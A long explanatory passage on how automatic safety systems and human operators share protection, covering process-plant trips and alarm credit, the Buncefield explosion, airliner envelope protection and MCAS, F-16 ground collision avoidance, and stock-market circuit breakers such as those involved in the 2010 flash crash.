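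The process safety time is 22 minutes, but the trip can use only the last two. Under a common rule, a safety function should respond within half the process safety time. Applying this rule to the full 22 minutes would allow an 11-minute response, which would finish nine minutes after the vessel burst. Applying it to the two minutes after the trip point gives a limit of 60 seconds, which the 55-second response just meets.

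Ed Marszal, the president of Kenexis, sits on the committee that maintains IEC 61511. In January 2025 he said on the company's podcast that the next edition would base the requirement on a new term, maximum equipment response time. This time starts when the sensor reaches the trip point, which leaves 100 seconds in the example. He also rejects the rule of half, arguing that the function only has to be faster than the time available.

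The rule provides a margin for ageing. Valves stick and deposits insulate sensors, so a trip that takes 55 seconds when new may take longer years later. Dearden (2022), in *Specifying SIF Response Time*, calls the rule "somewhat arbitrary" and calculates that it allows the response to slow by about 7% a year for ten years. He suggests assuming 0.5% a year for equipment that is unlikely to slow down, 2% for valves handling clean fluids, and 7% where deposits are likely and better data are unavailable. At 2% a year, the response slows by 22% in ten years, so a new trip could safely use up to 82% of the process safety time. A fixed limit of half is therefore stricter than necessary for clean equipment and may be too lenient for equipment that clogs quickly.

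### When an alarm counts as a layer

In the reactor example, the alarm sounds 16 minutes before the vessel would burst. Safety analysts give credit for the operator's response only under strict conditions.

Credit for operator response requires that the response be independent of the cause of the problem. An operator who caused the problem gets no credit for correcting it, because the fatigue or bad instructions behind the first mistake may still be present. Bridges and Clark (2011), in *LOPA and Human Reliability*, also exclude colleagues and supervisors in the same group, since people who work together come to trust each other and may not check each other's work. The alarm also needs its own sensor. If a level sensor freezes and the control system overfills a tank, an alarm that uses the same sensor will not sound.

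The operator also needs to know what to do. The IEC guidance calls for a documented response, training and enough time to act. Bridges, Dowell and Massello (2026), in *Human Response IPLs and Human Error Prevention IPLs (beyond administrative controls)*, give no credit if the operator would have to diagnose an unfamiliar fault, and they want each operator to practise each response about once a year. The action must also be physically possible. Bridges and Clark mention manual valves that take several people more than an hour to close.

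Estimates of the minimum time differ widely. Akintoye and Harrow use 20 to 30 minutes, from the 2007 edition of EEMUA 191, an industry guide to alarm systems. Bridges and colleagues accept anything over 5 minutes for a response from the control room and over 10 minutes for one out in the plant. They also want the time allowed for the response to be at most half the process safety time. For the reactor, that is 8 of its 16 minutes, so by their figures the alarm gets credit if the operator can open the valve from the control room, but not if she has to walk to it. By the EEMUA figure, it gets no credit in either case.

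Akintoye and Harrow show how often the longer minimum rules alarms out. They first estimate the time from the alarm to the hazard with a simple formula:

time available = (dangerous value − alarm setting) / rate of change

They then simulate the plant to check the estimate, because the rate of change is rarely constant. In one case, a gas compressor has an alarm at 80°C and a design limit of 120°C. To leave 20 minutes between the two, the temperature could rise by no more than 2°C a minute, but in the simulation it rises faster. The time is also far too short in the other two cases, high pressure in a distillation column and low liquid level at its base. They conclude that none of the three alarms can count as a safety layer.

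Analysts usually credit an alarm that meets all the conditions with a tenfold reduction in the estimated risk, which assumes that the operator fails one time in ten. HSE's *Operator Response within Instrumented Safety Functions*, guidance from the British workplace safety regulator, keeps the IEC's 2003 boundary. A company may claim a factor of up to ten for a well-managed alarm. To claim more, it must design and maintain the whole chain, from the sensor through the operator to the valve, as a safety instrumented system. The trade article *Operator Actions and Interventions In Functional Safety* adds that a higher claim needs a detailed analysis of human reliability.

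### What the operator's credit is worth

Layer of protection analysis multiplies the frequency of an initial failure by the chance that each layer fails. If the cooling pump fails once in ten years, the operator misses one alarm in ten and the trip fails one time in a hundred, the vessel bursts with a frequency of:

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.01 = 0.0001 per year

| Case | Operator fails | Trip fails | Expected interval between accidents |
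|---|---|---|---|
| Operator gets credit | 1 in 10 | 1 in 100 | 10,000 years |
| Operator gets no credit | Always | 1 in 100 | 1,000 years |
| No credit, better trip | Always | 1 in 1,000 | 10,000 years |
| The initial failure also disables the alarm and the trip | Always | Always | 10 years |

A large site has many such hazards, so it would have accidents more often than once in a thousand years. With 50 of them, the site would expect an accident every 200 years with the operator's credit and every 20 years without it.

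A company that gives no credit for operator response can make up the difference with better equipment. According to calculations in the IEC guidance, a trip with one switch, one relay and one valve fails about once in 130 demands, while a system with three sensors, three logic channels and two valves fails about once in 3,300. Replacing the operator's tenfold credit roughly means moving from the simple trip to the redundant one, and buying and testing more equipment.

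The last row of the table is the most important caveat. Multiplying the probabilities is valid only if the layers fail independently.

### Grace periods in nuclear plants

Nuclear regulators can avoid having to estimate how reliable a hurried operator is by setting a grace period during which the plant must handle an accident without operator action. In Germany, automatic systems must control an accident for the first 30 minutes. The American standard on manual actions instead sets criteria that each action must meet.

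Bridges and colleagues cite a 1983 handbook on human reliability in nuclear control rooms, which estimates that a worker diagnoses a problem correctly 90% of the time when given at least 10 minutes and 99% of the time when given 40 minutes. These figures support the tenfold credit at 10 minutes. Bridges and colleagues usually allow 10 minutes for deciding, but only 5 in simple plants where the alarm has an obvious meaning.

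The German period is three to six times as long as the minimum that Bridges and colleagues accept in a chemical plant. Part of the reason is that a grace period has to cover accidents that a crew may need time to understand, whereas a creditable alarm in a chemical plant calls for a response the operator has already practised. A fixed period is also simpler to enforce, but designers have to automate every action needed within it, including those a person could easily do in time.

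### Buncefield, 11 December 2005

Petrol overflowed from a tank at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, and exploded early on a Sunday morning, after both the gauge that operators relied on and an automatic switch had failed. *Buncefield*, the report by the Competent Authority (the two regulators responsible for major hazards), describes the sequence of events.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 18:50, 10 December | Petrol starts to flow into Tank 912, which holds 6 million litres |
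| 03:05, 11 December | The gauge sticks, and the displayed level stops rising |
| 05:37 | Petrol starts to spill from vents in the roof |
| 06:01 | Someone presses the fire alarm, which starts a water pump that probably ignites the vapour |

More than 250,000 litres had escaped, and the vapour cloud was about 360 metres across. The explosion injured over 40 people but killed nobody, and the fire burned for five days.

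The Buncefield supervisors had two and a half hours between the gauge sticking and the overflow, five times the longest minimum that Akintoye and Harrow recommend for an alarm. About 1.4 million litres flowed into the tank during that time, at the rate of 550 cubic metres an hour reported in Process Engineering's *Buncefield blast linked to faulty controls* (2006). But the supervisors relied on the alarms, and all three alarms took their reading from the stuck gauge. A layer of protection analysis would therefore have counted the display and the alarms as one defence, and given the supervisors no credit against a stuck gauge.

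A level reading that stays still while a tank is filling is a sign of trouble. The gauge software could compare expected and measured movement and raise an alarm if they differed. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre (JRC), nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night. The control room also had only one screen for the gauges, and the window for Tank 912 was at or near the back of a stack of others.

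The independent high-level switch should have closed the valves automatically. A padlock had to hold its test lever in the working position. The contractor's staff seem to have thought the padlock was only meant to prevent tampering, and they fitted the switch without it. After a test, the lever either stayed in the inoperable position or could fall into it, so the trip passed its tests but would not work afterwards.

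The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, a rate of about 50 a year. Not every fault put the tank at risk of overflowing, but the rate is far higher than the one failure in ten years assumed in the example. Supervisors often freed the gauge themselves and did not always log the fault, so the operations manager did not know how unreliable it was. One supervisor had asked for a second high-level switch because he no longer trusted the gauges.

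Even a supervisor who noticed the overfilling would have had trouble stopping it. The screen had a red emergency stop button that had never been connected, and some supervisors did not know this. Staff elsewhere controlled the pipeline, and apart from the high-level switch, the only ways to shut it in an emergency were to telephone another terminal or use a manual call point on the neighbouring site. Shortly before the explosion the flow rose to 900 cubic metres an hour, and nobody told the supervisors.

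Five companies were later convicted and had to pay almost £10 million in fines and costs, according to HSE's *Buncefield response*. The Buncefield Major Incident Investigation Board's *Recommendations on the design and operation of fuel storage sites* called for high-integrity systems to keep fuel in its tanks. Such a system reduces dependence on supervisors, but the people who tested and maintained the automatic switch at Buncefield also made errors, and they had months to notice them.

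### Whether operators earn a tenfold credit

*Benchmarking Industry Practices for the Use of Alarms As Safeguards* (2013) reports that some companies give no credit for operator response to alarms, while others credit it with up to a hundredfold reduction in risk. Bridges and colleagues, who advise process companies, defend the tenfold credit. They argue that instruments fail too, and that an operator, unlike an automatic trip, can recognise a false alarm and avoid an unnecessary shutdown.

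Their main evidence is a set of drills at three chemical companies in Malaysia, Canada and the United States. A supervisor or engineer, usually with little warning, handed a randomly chosen operator a card describing an alarm and timed the response. The operators had between 10 and 30 minutes, depending on the alarm, and took between 2.2 and 7.0 minutes on average. Nobody failed in 98 drills covering 12 alarms.

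If all 98 drills are comparable, a failure rate above about 3% is unlikely. But no single alarm had more than 12 drills, and showing with 95% confidence that the failure rate for one alarm is below 10% takes 29 drills without a failure. The case for the credit therefore depends on pooling the alarms, which Bridges and colleagues justify by arguing that operators respond to similar alarms in similar ways.

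As Bridges and colleagues acknowledge, the drills also could not show how often operators miss an alarm, because the card told them there was one. If 3% of responses fail after the operator has noticed the alarm, she can miss about 7% of alarms before the total failure rate reaches 10%. Operators are most likely to miss an alarm when many sound together. The Institution of Chemical Engineers describes an alarm flood as more alarms than an operator can manage, for example over ten in ten minutes. The drills did not reproduce these conditions, because the operator received one card at a time.

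Calculated error rates are higher than those in the drills. Bridges and Clark estimate an error rate of about 5% in the best case, with good procedures, training and rested staff, which analysts round up to 10%. Any condition that more than doubles the error rate therefore pushes it above the 10% assumed in the credit. They estimate that fatigue can multiply the rate by up to 20.

Bridges and colleagues have since developed a formula that multiplies a minimum error rate of 0.08% by factors for practice and working conditions. For an operator who practises once a year, with everything else at its standard value, it gives about 2.2%. However, they rate the normal procedure in the process industry as no more than 75% accurate, which multiplies the error rate by 20 and raises the result to 44%. By their rule, any result above 10% earns no credit. A very obvious alarm or plenty of spare time would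 lower the figure, but their method implies that a typical plant has to improve its procedures before it can claim the credit.

Buncefield's supervisors worked 12-hour shifts and sometimes 84 hours in seven days. In the same table, working more than 80 hours a week also multiplies the error rate by 20. Such a week would raise the chance of a failed response from the 2.2% starting point to 44%, even with perfect procedures and a working gauge.

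## Flight envelope protection and the authority of pilots

Most chemical plants can shut down if an operator misses an alarm, but an airliner has to keep flying. Envelope protection therefore leaves the pilot in control while limiting what the controls can command, which keeps the aircraft within safe ranges of speed, bank, load and angle of attack (the angle at which the air meets the wing). If the angle of attack grows too large, the wing stalls and loses much of its lift.

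These functions exist to prevent loss of control in flight, which accounted for 32% of fatal airliner accidents between 2005 and 2025, according to Airbus' *Safety Beyond Standard* (2026).

### From the sensors to the elevator

On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers read the pilot's controls and move the control surfaces. The Airbus A320, the first airliner that pilots fly mainly through digital computers, was certified in early 1988 (Briere, Favre and Traverse, 2001, in *The Avionics Handbook*).

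Suppose an A320 pilot pulls the sidestick fully back to avoid a mountain. Vanes on the nose measure the angle of attack, probes measure the airspeed, and accelerometers and gyroscopes measure load and attitude. The flight control computers compare readings from three independent sets of these instruments. If the three angles of attack are 4.1°, 4.3° and 19°, a computer that takes the middle value uses 4.3°, whereas the average would be 9.1°.

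The computers then convert the stick's position into a target, normally a load factor, which is lift divided by weight and is measured in g. The fully back position sets a target of 2.5 g. Once the angle of attack passes a threshold, the stick position sets a target angle of attack instead, and the fully back position sets a maximum just short of the stall. The computers calculate how far to move the elevators, the hinged surfaces on the tail that raise or lower the nose, and signal the hydraulic actuators to move them. The cycle repeats many times a second.

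### Hard limits and soft limits

Airbus and Boeing disagree about what should happen when a pilot tries to exceed a limit. In normal law, the set of rules that applies when everything works, an Airbus has hard limits, which it does not exceed however hard the pilot pulls. A fly-by-wire Boeing has soft limits, which make the controls heavier as the aircraft approaches the edge of the envelope. The pilot can push through them in an emergency, as the magazine Airways explains. The A320 figures below come from *A320 Flight Controls*, a study guide for pilots.

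| | Airbus A320, normal law | Boeing 777, normal mode |
|---|---|---|
| Load factor | −1 g to +2.5 g | No fixed limit |
| Pitch | 15° nose-down to 30° nose-up | No fixed limit |
| Bank | 67° | Control wheel resists beyond about 35° |
| Angle of attack | Maximum just short of the stall | Control column gets much heavier near the stall |
| High speed | Computers raise the nose | Control column gets heavier |

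The A320's bank limit follows from its load limit. A level turn at bank angle φ requires a load factor of 1/cos φ, which is 2.56 g at 67°.

Hard limits save the pilot time. A pilot avoiding a mountain can immediately pull the stick all the way back, and the computers hold the wing close to its maximum lift. On an aircraft without this protection, the pilot has to find the edge of the stall by feel and usually stays some way short of it. Airbus (2023) describes the purpose of the protection as giving the pilot the best performance while reducing the risk of overstressing the aircraft or losing control.

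Supporters of soft limits argue that an aircraft can survive more than its limits allow. Regulators require the structure to withstand 1.5 times the highest load expected in service, so an airliner limited to 2.5 g should hold together up to 3.75 g. A pilot about to hit the ground would accept structural damage to avoid it. Supporters often cite China Airlines Flight 006, a Boeing 747 that fell about 30,000 feet over the Pacific in 1985. The crew recovered at roughly 5 g and landed the badly damaged aircraft. However, the dive began when the 747 rolled over after an engine lost power, and a hard bank limit might have prevented the roll.

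Accident statistics do not settle the disagreement. Airbus credits envelope protection with helping to cut the rate of fatal loss-of-control accidents by 90% compared with aircraft that are not fly-by-wire, but Airbus sells the aircraft, and newer airliners also have better displays and autopilots. Airbus's *Further Preventing Loss of Control In-flight* similarly compares third-generation jets with the fourth generation, which includes the Boeing 777 and 787. The comparison therefore supports envelope protection in general, not hard limits over soft ones.

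A soft limit works only if the pilot notices the heavier controls and responds, whereas a hard limit doesn't need the pilot's attention but does need correct measurements.

### Fallback laws and Air France 447

Engineers have long considered it worse for a control surface to move wrongly than for a function to be lost. When Airbus put digital controls on the flaps and spoilers of the A310 in the early 1980s, the designers accepted that the system might sometimes fail, because the crew could manage with a higher workload. But according to Briere and colleagues, it had to be extremely improbable that a surface would move by itself.

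The same reasoning applies to fallback laws. If the computers lose too many sensors, or the readings disagree, they stop enforcing limits that they can no longer calculate reliably. An Airbus switches from normal law to alternate law, which drops most protections. After further failures it switches to direct law, in which the control surfaces follow the stick directly. *Flight Control Laws* calls this a progressive degradation. Boeing's equivalents are secondary and direct modes. In a fallback law, the pilot has to keep the aircraft's limits in mind (Airbus, 2023).

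The pilot therefore gains authority just when the instruments are least reliable. On 1 June 2009, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 flying from Rio de Janeiro to Paris with 228 people on board, was cruising over the Atlantic at 35,000 feet.

| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| 02:10:05 | Ice crystals block the speed probes, the autopilot disconnects and alternate law takes effect |
| 02:10:51 | A stall warning starts and sounds for 54 seconds |
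| About 02:11 | The aircraft peaks near 38,000 feet, stalled |
| 02:14:28 | The aircraft hits the sea, killing everyone on board |

One of the pilots pulled the nose up after the autopilot disconnected and kept pulling for most of the descent. In normal law, the computers would have held the angle of attack below the stall angle. The speed readings recovered within about a minute, but the aircraft stayed in alternate law for the rest of the flight.

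The stall warning was also confusing. When the measured airspeed fell below 60 knots, the computers rejected the angle-of-attack readings as invalid and the warning stopped. Lowering the nose was the right thing to do, but it raised the measured speed and brought the warning back.

Airbus describes three barriers against loss of control: the autopilot, a crew that understands the situation, and envelope protection. The iced probes disabled the autopilot and the protection at the same moment and left the crew with misleading instruments. Bainbridge had warned about operators having to take over suddenly from an automatic system.

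Airbus has since developed ways to keep more of the automation working. One upgrade estimates airspeed to within 15 knots from the angle of attack, weight and load factor, so the autopilot can stay engaged even if all the ordinary speed readings are lost. If the estimate fails too, the autopilot can still hold the aircraft level on a steady heading. Another upgrade limits how far the pilot can raise the nose in alternate law when the flaps are retracted. Alternate law previously had no pitch protection.

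Airlines have been slow to install the software. By February 2026, 20% of the A320 family had the pitch limit, and none of the A330s did, although Air France 447 was an A330. Airbus provides the software free of charge to eligible operators and says that installation takes less than five hours.

### When protection acts on bad data

Fallback laws help only if the computers detect that the data are wrong. On 7 October 2008, they failed to do so on Qantas Flight 72, an A330 cruising at 37,000 feet off Western Australia. *In-flight upset* (2011), the final report of the Australian Transport Safety Bureau (ATSB), traces the accident to one of the three units that process sensor data. The unit had started to mislabel some values, so the flight control computers could receive a value for another quantity labelled as an angle of attack.

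The computers normally averaged the first two angles of attack and used the third as a check. If either of the first two jumped away from the others, they ignored it and used a stored value for 1.2 seconds. This worked for a single false spike, but if another arrived just as the 1.2 seconds ran out, the computers accepted it. With a true angle of 2° and a spike of 50°, for example, the average would be 26°, which would mean a deep stall.

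The computers commanded the nose down for less than two seconds, and the aircraft lost 650 feet. The movement threw almost everyone without a seat belt against the ceiling. It injured at least 110 of the 303 passengers and nine of the 12 crew. The command was too brief for the pilots to prevent the injuries. A second, milder pitch-down followed less than three minutes later.

The designers' reviews, simulations and tests in 1991 and 1992 had all missed this weakness. ATSB found that the design still met the certification requirements, though Airbus redesigned the algorithm. Regulators allow a failure with "hazardous" effects about once in 10 million flight hours and one with "catastrophic" effects about once in a billion. The weakness had caused one pitch-down in 28 million hours, which was within the "hazardous" limit, and ATSB judged that a worse outcome was very unlikely.

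On 5 November 2014, two of the three angle-of-attack vanes on Lufthansa Flight 1829, an A321 climbing out of Bilbao, froze at the same angle. Because their readings matched, the flight computers rejected the third vane's reading, which was correct. The angle of attack that triggers the automatic protection falls as an aircraft approaches the speed of sound. As the A321 accelerated, this threshold dropped below the frozen value, and the computers pushed the nose down. The aircraft lost about 4,000 feet.

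The crew levelled off by holding the sidestick back. After consulting the airline's engineers, they switched off one of the air data units, which put the aircraft into alternate law and removed the protection that was pushing the nose down. Alternate law had contributed to the loss of Air France 447, but here it solved the problem. That December, European regulators warned that in the worst case even holding the sidestick fully back might not stop such a descent. They instructed crews to switch off two of the three air data units if it happened again.

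A soft limit would have let the Lufthansa crew overpower the falsely triggered protection, but it would have done little for the passengers on Qantas 72, because the pitch-down lasted less than two seconds.

### MCAS and the time assumed for pilots

The Boeing 737 MAX is not a fly-by-wire aircraft in the sense used above, but its Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) resembled envelope protection in that it acted automatically on a measured angle of attack. Boeing had fitted larger engines, which tended to push the nose up at high angles of attack. MCAS countered this by tilting the stabilizer, the horizontal tail surface, to bring the nose down. It did not enforce a limit, so it was not envelope protection in the strict sense, and pilots could stop or reverse it with switches on the control wheel. In the aircraft as originally delivered, one faulty sensor could set MCAS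 off.

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed after false readings from an angle-of-attack sensor triggered automatic nose-down trim. Lion Air Flight 610 crashed off Indonesia on 29 October 2018, killing 189 people, and Ethiopian Airlines Flight 302 crashed on 10 March 2019, killing 157. The left sensor read about 20° too high on the first aircraft and 59° higher than the right one on the second.

Boeing's safety assessment had to predict how pilots would respond, just as a refinery's has to judge whether an operator can be relied on to respond to an alarm. Boeing assumed that pilots would easily recognise the unwanted movement. Following guidance from the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), it also assumed that they would take "immediate action" to correct it, which meant about four seconds in total, one to recognise the problem and three to react. On that basis, Boeing classified the hazard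 as "major", a lower category than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". A congressional inquiry later found that in 2012 one of Boeing's own test pilots had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator and called the result catastrophic.

The US National Transportation Safety Board criticised these assumptions in September 2019. Its report, *Assumptions Used in the Safety Assessment Process*, notes that Boeing's simulator tests moved the stabilizer but did not reproduce the sensor fault that caused the movement. In the real flights, the same fault also set off a continuous stall warning that shook the captain's control column, and alerts that the two pilots' speed and altitude readings disagreed. Bridges and colleagues' alarm drills had a similar gap, because operators received a card describing only one alarm.

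Three crews faced the fault and responded differently. The day before the Lion Air crash, pilots flying the same aircraft countered several nose-down trim movements, switched off the electric trim, and flew to their destination using the manual trim wheel. The crew that crashed the next day countered more than 20 movements in six minutes, the last few only partly. The Ethiopian crew discussed the cutout switches and apparently used them, but the aircraft was still trimmed nose-down. The flight data suggest that they later restored the electric trim, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The NTSB issued seven recommendations, and its chairman said the crews had not reacted as Boeing and the FAA had assumed.

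The timing of MCAS made the problem worse. If the sensor still showed a high angle of attack five seconds after the pilot stopped trimming, MCAS moved the stabilizer again. If each movement was 2.5° and the pilot reversed only 2°, the stabilizer would be 2.5° further nose-down after five rounds. The pilot and the automatic system were adjusting the same surface at similar speeds, which designers of layered control try to avoid.

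Boeing's redesigned system compares both sensors, moves the stabilizer at most once for each high-angle event and never moves it further than the pilot can counter with the control column. The FAA cleared the aircraft to fly again in November 2020. With the new limits, the aircraft's safety depends much less on how quickly a pilot diagnoses the fault.

### The A320 recall of November 2025

On 30 October 2025, JetBlue Flight 1230, an A320 flying from Cancun to Newark, suddenly pitched down in smooth air at 35,000 feet. It lost only about 100 feet, but 18 passengers and four flight attendants had minor injuries, according to NTSB Reports (2025), an independent site that copies the board's records. The pilots diverted to Tampa.

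Two elevator and aileron computers (ELACs) share the main work of moving the A320's control surfaces, and either can take over from the other. BEA's *Incident to the Airbus A320 registered N605JB operated by JetBlue on 30/10/2025*, a notice from the French accident investigators, reports that the aircraft pitched down for four to five seconds, probably as one ELAC handed over to the other. The autopilot, a slower automatic layer than the ELACs, stayed engaged and recovered from the fault without the pilots.

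Four weeks later, Airbus said that intense solar radiation might corrupt data critical to the flight controls, as Castanet's *Airlines adopt software fix for Airbus A320* reported. A high-energy particle can flip a single bit in a computer's memory. Flipping the first bit of an eight-bit number can turn 4 into 132. Aircraft computers normally guard against this by using error-detecting codes or by storing important values three times and comparing the copies.

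The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) issued an emergency directive on 28 November requiring airlines to replace or modify the affected computers before the next flight. The recall covered around 6,000 aircraft (ch-aviation, *Airbus recalls around 6,000 A320s*). About two-thirds of them only had to go back to the previous software version, according to industry sources quoted by RNZ (2025). By 1 December, fewer than 100 were still waiting for the fix, according to SIDC, a Belgian solar research centre.

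Version L104, the software that airlines removed, was a safety upgrade. Airbus' *A320 Family Digest of available enhancements* (2024) lists it among the measures that keep envelope protection available after failures. EASA says the update introduced the susceptibility. In *Technical information on Airbus A320 recall*, a contributor to a system-safety mailing list guessed that the programmers had added a function without protecting the data it needed. Nobody has confirmed this, but extending protection to more failures requires more software, which can contain its own faults.

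Investigators have published little since then. Their record lists a concern with the design of the ELAC software as a possible contributing factor, based on a preliminary assessment by Airbus. They examined the computers at Thales, which made them, and sent other parts of the aircraft to their manufacturers. EASA's *Airworthiness Directive 2026-0134* (2026), which replaced the emergency directive in July, still describes the malfunction as a possible contributing factor. It keeps the ban on L104 and warns that, in the worst case, the elevators could move far enough to overload the aircraft's structure.

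The radiation explanation is also unproven. Nautilus' *Extreme Space Weather Could Delay Your Next Flight* reports a 2026 study in which University of Surrey researchers link the grounding to cosmic radiation. They studied radiation levels at flight altitudes but did not examine the aircraft. The ATSB considered a particle strike as a trigger for the Qantas 72 fault but could not establish whether one had occurred. A flipped bit leaves no physical damage, so investigators may never prove that radiation caused one.

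### Automatic ground collision avoidance

Fighter pilots must often fly fast and close to the ground, so a system that pulled them away early would interfere with their work. Warnings alone are not enough, because high g can make a pilot lose consciousness. The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, which the US Air Force began using on its F-16s in 2014, takes control only when the pilot has almost no time left to act.

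The computer repeatedly predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up at 5 g, and compares this path with a digital map of the terrain. When the path is about to touch a safety margin above the ground, the system flies the manoeuvre and then returns control to the pilot, who can override the system at any time. The developers' first requirement was to do no harm, followed by not impeding the pilot and then avoiding collisions.

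An F-16 diving at 30° and 250 metres per second loses 125 metres of height every second. A 5 g pull-up takes about another 210 metres, not counting the height lost while rolling upright.

| Who pulls up | Time allowed to react | Lowest height at which to start |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic system | None | 210 m |
| Pilot responding to a warning | 2 s | 460 m |
| Pilot responding as Boeing assumed for MCAS | 4 s | 710 m |

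A warning at 460 metres would sound during many ordinary practice attacks, and pilots would learn to ignore it. Flight tests suggested that pilots rarely objected to an automatic pull-up if they had less than about 1.5 seconds left to start their own. An alert pilot would usually have pulled up by then, so the system takes very little time away from the pilot. The switch on the overfilling tank, by contrast, shortened the time the operator had to avoid a shutdown.

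By the early 2020s, the US Air Force credited the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System with saving at least ten F-16s and their pilots. In 2016, a student lost consciousness in a hard turn, and his aircraft dived from about 17,000 feet while his instructor shouted over the radio for him to recover. The system pulled the aircraft out of the dive. Engineers use the term runtime assurance for a simple monitor that overrides another controller at the last safe moment, and they also use this method with learned controllers.

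The system depends on its map and its estimate of the aircraft's position, so errors in either could make it act too late or unnecessarily. It also does not protect a landing F-16, because it switches off when the pilot lowers the landing gear.

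## Circuit breakers and trading halts in financial markets

The F-16's collision avoidance system takes over because the pilot has run out of time, whereas stock exchanges use automatic protection to give people more time. When prices move too far or too fast, the exchange automatically stops trading so that people can find out why. This works because a share's price, unlike the level in a filling tank, stays where it is while nobody trades. The events behind the price move may still get worse in the meantime, and related products may keep trading elsewhere.

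The people who use the time during a trading halt are mainly traders and risk managers at competing firms. Exchange officials decide little, because the rules fix when a halt starts and how long it lasts.

### The rules

US exchanges adopted market-wide halts after the crash of 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones index of leading shares fell 22.6% in a day, according to IEX's *Price discovery during market wide circuit breakers*. Market-wide trading now halts when the S&P 500, an index of 500 large companies, falls 7%, 13% or 20% from its previous close. People's Pundit Daily (2020) gives the halting times. South Korea also has a narrower measure, the sidecar, which stops only program trading (computer-driven orders, often linked to index futures).

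| Mechanism | Trigger | What stops | Duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| US market-wide, levels 1 and 2 | Index down 7% or 13% before 3:25 p.m. | All US shares | 15 minutes |
| US market-wide, level 3 | Index down 20% at any time | All US shares | Rest of the day |
| US price bands | Quotes stuck at the edge of the band for 15 seconds | One stock | 5 minutes |
| Pause on the Chicago futures exchange CME | A price jump that could set off a chain of automatic sales | One futures contract | Seconds |
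| South Korean sidecar | Index futures up or down 5% for one minute | Program trading | 5 minutes |
| South Korean circuit breaker, levels 1 and 2 | Index down 8% or 15% | The whole market segment | 20 minutes, then a 10-minute auction |

The US stock market regulator, the Securities and Exchange Commission, approved the price bands on 31 May 2012, according to its *New Measures to Address Market Volatility*. For a large company's stock, the bands normally lie 5% above and below its average price over the previous five minutes. If the average is $100, nobody can trade below $95. If the lowest asking price drops to $95, buyers have 15 seconds to buy all the shares offered at that price. If they don't, trading pauses for five minutes and restarts with an auction.

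The price bands limit how fast a stock can fall, but not how far. A stock that loses 1% a minute stays inside its bands, because its five-minute average price is only about 2.5% above the current price, yet after an hour it would have lost 45%. The market-wide rule limits the total fall, but only for the index.

### Five seconds on 6 May 2010

The bands replaced a simpler scheme that regulators introduced after the "flash crash" of 6 May 2010. The SEC and the futures regulator, the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), published their investigation of the crash in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010). MarketWatch's *SEC, CFTC blame algorithm for flash crash* (2010) reproduces an edited version of the report's summary.

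Prices had already fallen that day because of the Greek debt crisis. At 2:32 p.m. a fund company started a program to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts (futures on the S&P 500) worth about $4.1 billion. The program aimed to sell at a rate of 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price, and it finished in 20 minutes. The company had once taken more than five hours to sell that many contracts, when it combined some manual trading with programs that took account of price and time.

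| Time (p.m.) | Event |
|---|---|
| 2:41 to 2:44 | The E-mini falls about 3% |
| 2:45:13 to 2:45:27 | High-frequency traders trade 27,000 contracts, mostly with each other, and the price falls another 1.7% |
| 2:45:28 | CME's system pauses trading |
| 2:45:33 | Trading resumes and the price stabilises |
| 2:51 | The program finishes selling, with prices already rising |
| 3:08 | The E-mini is almost back to its level before the crash |

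Trading volume was a poor guide to how much the market could absorb. If 100,000 contracts change hands in a minute, the program sells 9,000 in the next. If fast traders then pass the same contracts back and forth until volume doubles, the program sells 18,000, even though no new buyer has appeared. By 2:45:28, orders to buy the E-mini had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

During the pause, traders could enter, change or cancel orders, but the exchange did not execute any (Institute for Financial Markets, 2011). Five seconds is too short for a person to work out what has gone wrong, but it was long enough for computers to place new buy orders and for some of the selling pressure to ease.

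CME Group (2010), which owns the exchange, credits the pause with the recovery. One event can't prove that, but the large seller's program kept selling, so prices did not recover simply because it had stopped. In *The Flash Crash*, Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues (2010) analysed individual E-mini trades and concluded that high-frequency traders did not cause the crash but made it worse by getting ahead of slower traders. They recommend short pauses followed by an auction, so that nobody gains by being first. According to FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash*, a committee advising both regulators agreed that the pause had worked but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news.

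The disruption in individual shares was worse and came after the E-mini had begun to recover. Many trading firms had their own automatic pauses, which stopped their systems when prices moved past a limit so that staff could check for bad data and excessive risk. These pauses were triggered at about the same time. Some firms then traded by hand, but they could follow only some of their stocks because volume had risen nearly tenfold. Others withdrew altogether. Sellers found almost no buyers, and some trades went through at a penny a share.

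Each firm's pause was sensible on its own, but together the pauses removed the buyers while the market stayed open, much as the data centres in Virginia protected themselves and left the grid with surplus power. A halt by the exchange avoids this because it stops buyers and sellers at the same time.

After the close, officials cancelled more than 20,000 trades at prices at least 60% away from those at 2:40. Many firms said they had been less willing to buy because they did not know which trades would be cancelled. The market-wide halts were not triggered, because their thresholds were higher than today's. Indexes already down over 4% fell a further 5% to 6%, so the present 7% threshold would probably have stopped trading for 15 minutes.

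### More than a thousand halts in one day

On 24 August 2015, trading halts on single securities interfered with one another. Before the market opened, the E-mini had fallen to its overnight limit of 5%, according to the SEC's *Equity Market Volatility on August 24, 2015* (2015). Exchanges then halted securities 1,278 times that day, and many of those securities were exchange-traded funds.

An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and is itself traded like a share. Trading firms keep its price close to the value of the basket by buying the fund and selling the shares when the fund is too cheap, and doing the reverse when it is too expensive. That morning, safeguards against a crash kept nearly half of the shares held by such funds from trading at the New York Stock Exchange (NYSE) open, according to InvestmentNews' *SEC report revisits sting of unsolved Aug. 24 market slide*. Firms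 could neither value the baskets nor sell the delayed shares, so they offered less for the funds, whose prices dropped to the edge of their bands.

A five-minute pause helps if the missing information arrives within five minutes. On the NYSE, a market maker on the trading floor often handles a difficult opening, which can take longer. A fund could therefore reopen while many of the stocks it held were still closed, then fall and halt again. Slow openings cannot be the whole explanation, because a fund that tracks stocks on Nasdaq, which opens electronically, also swung violently. The exchanges have since changed the procedure so that other venues wait for a stock's home exchange to reopen it.

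### Knight Capital and the controls inside firms

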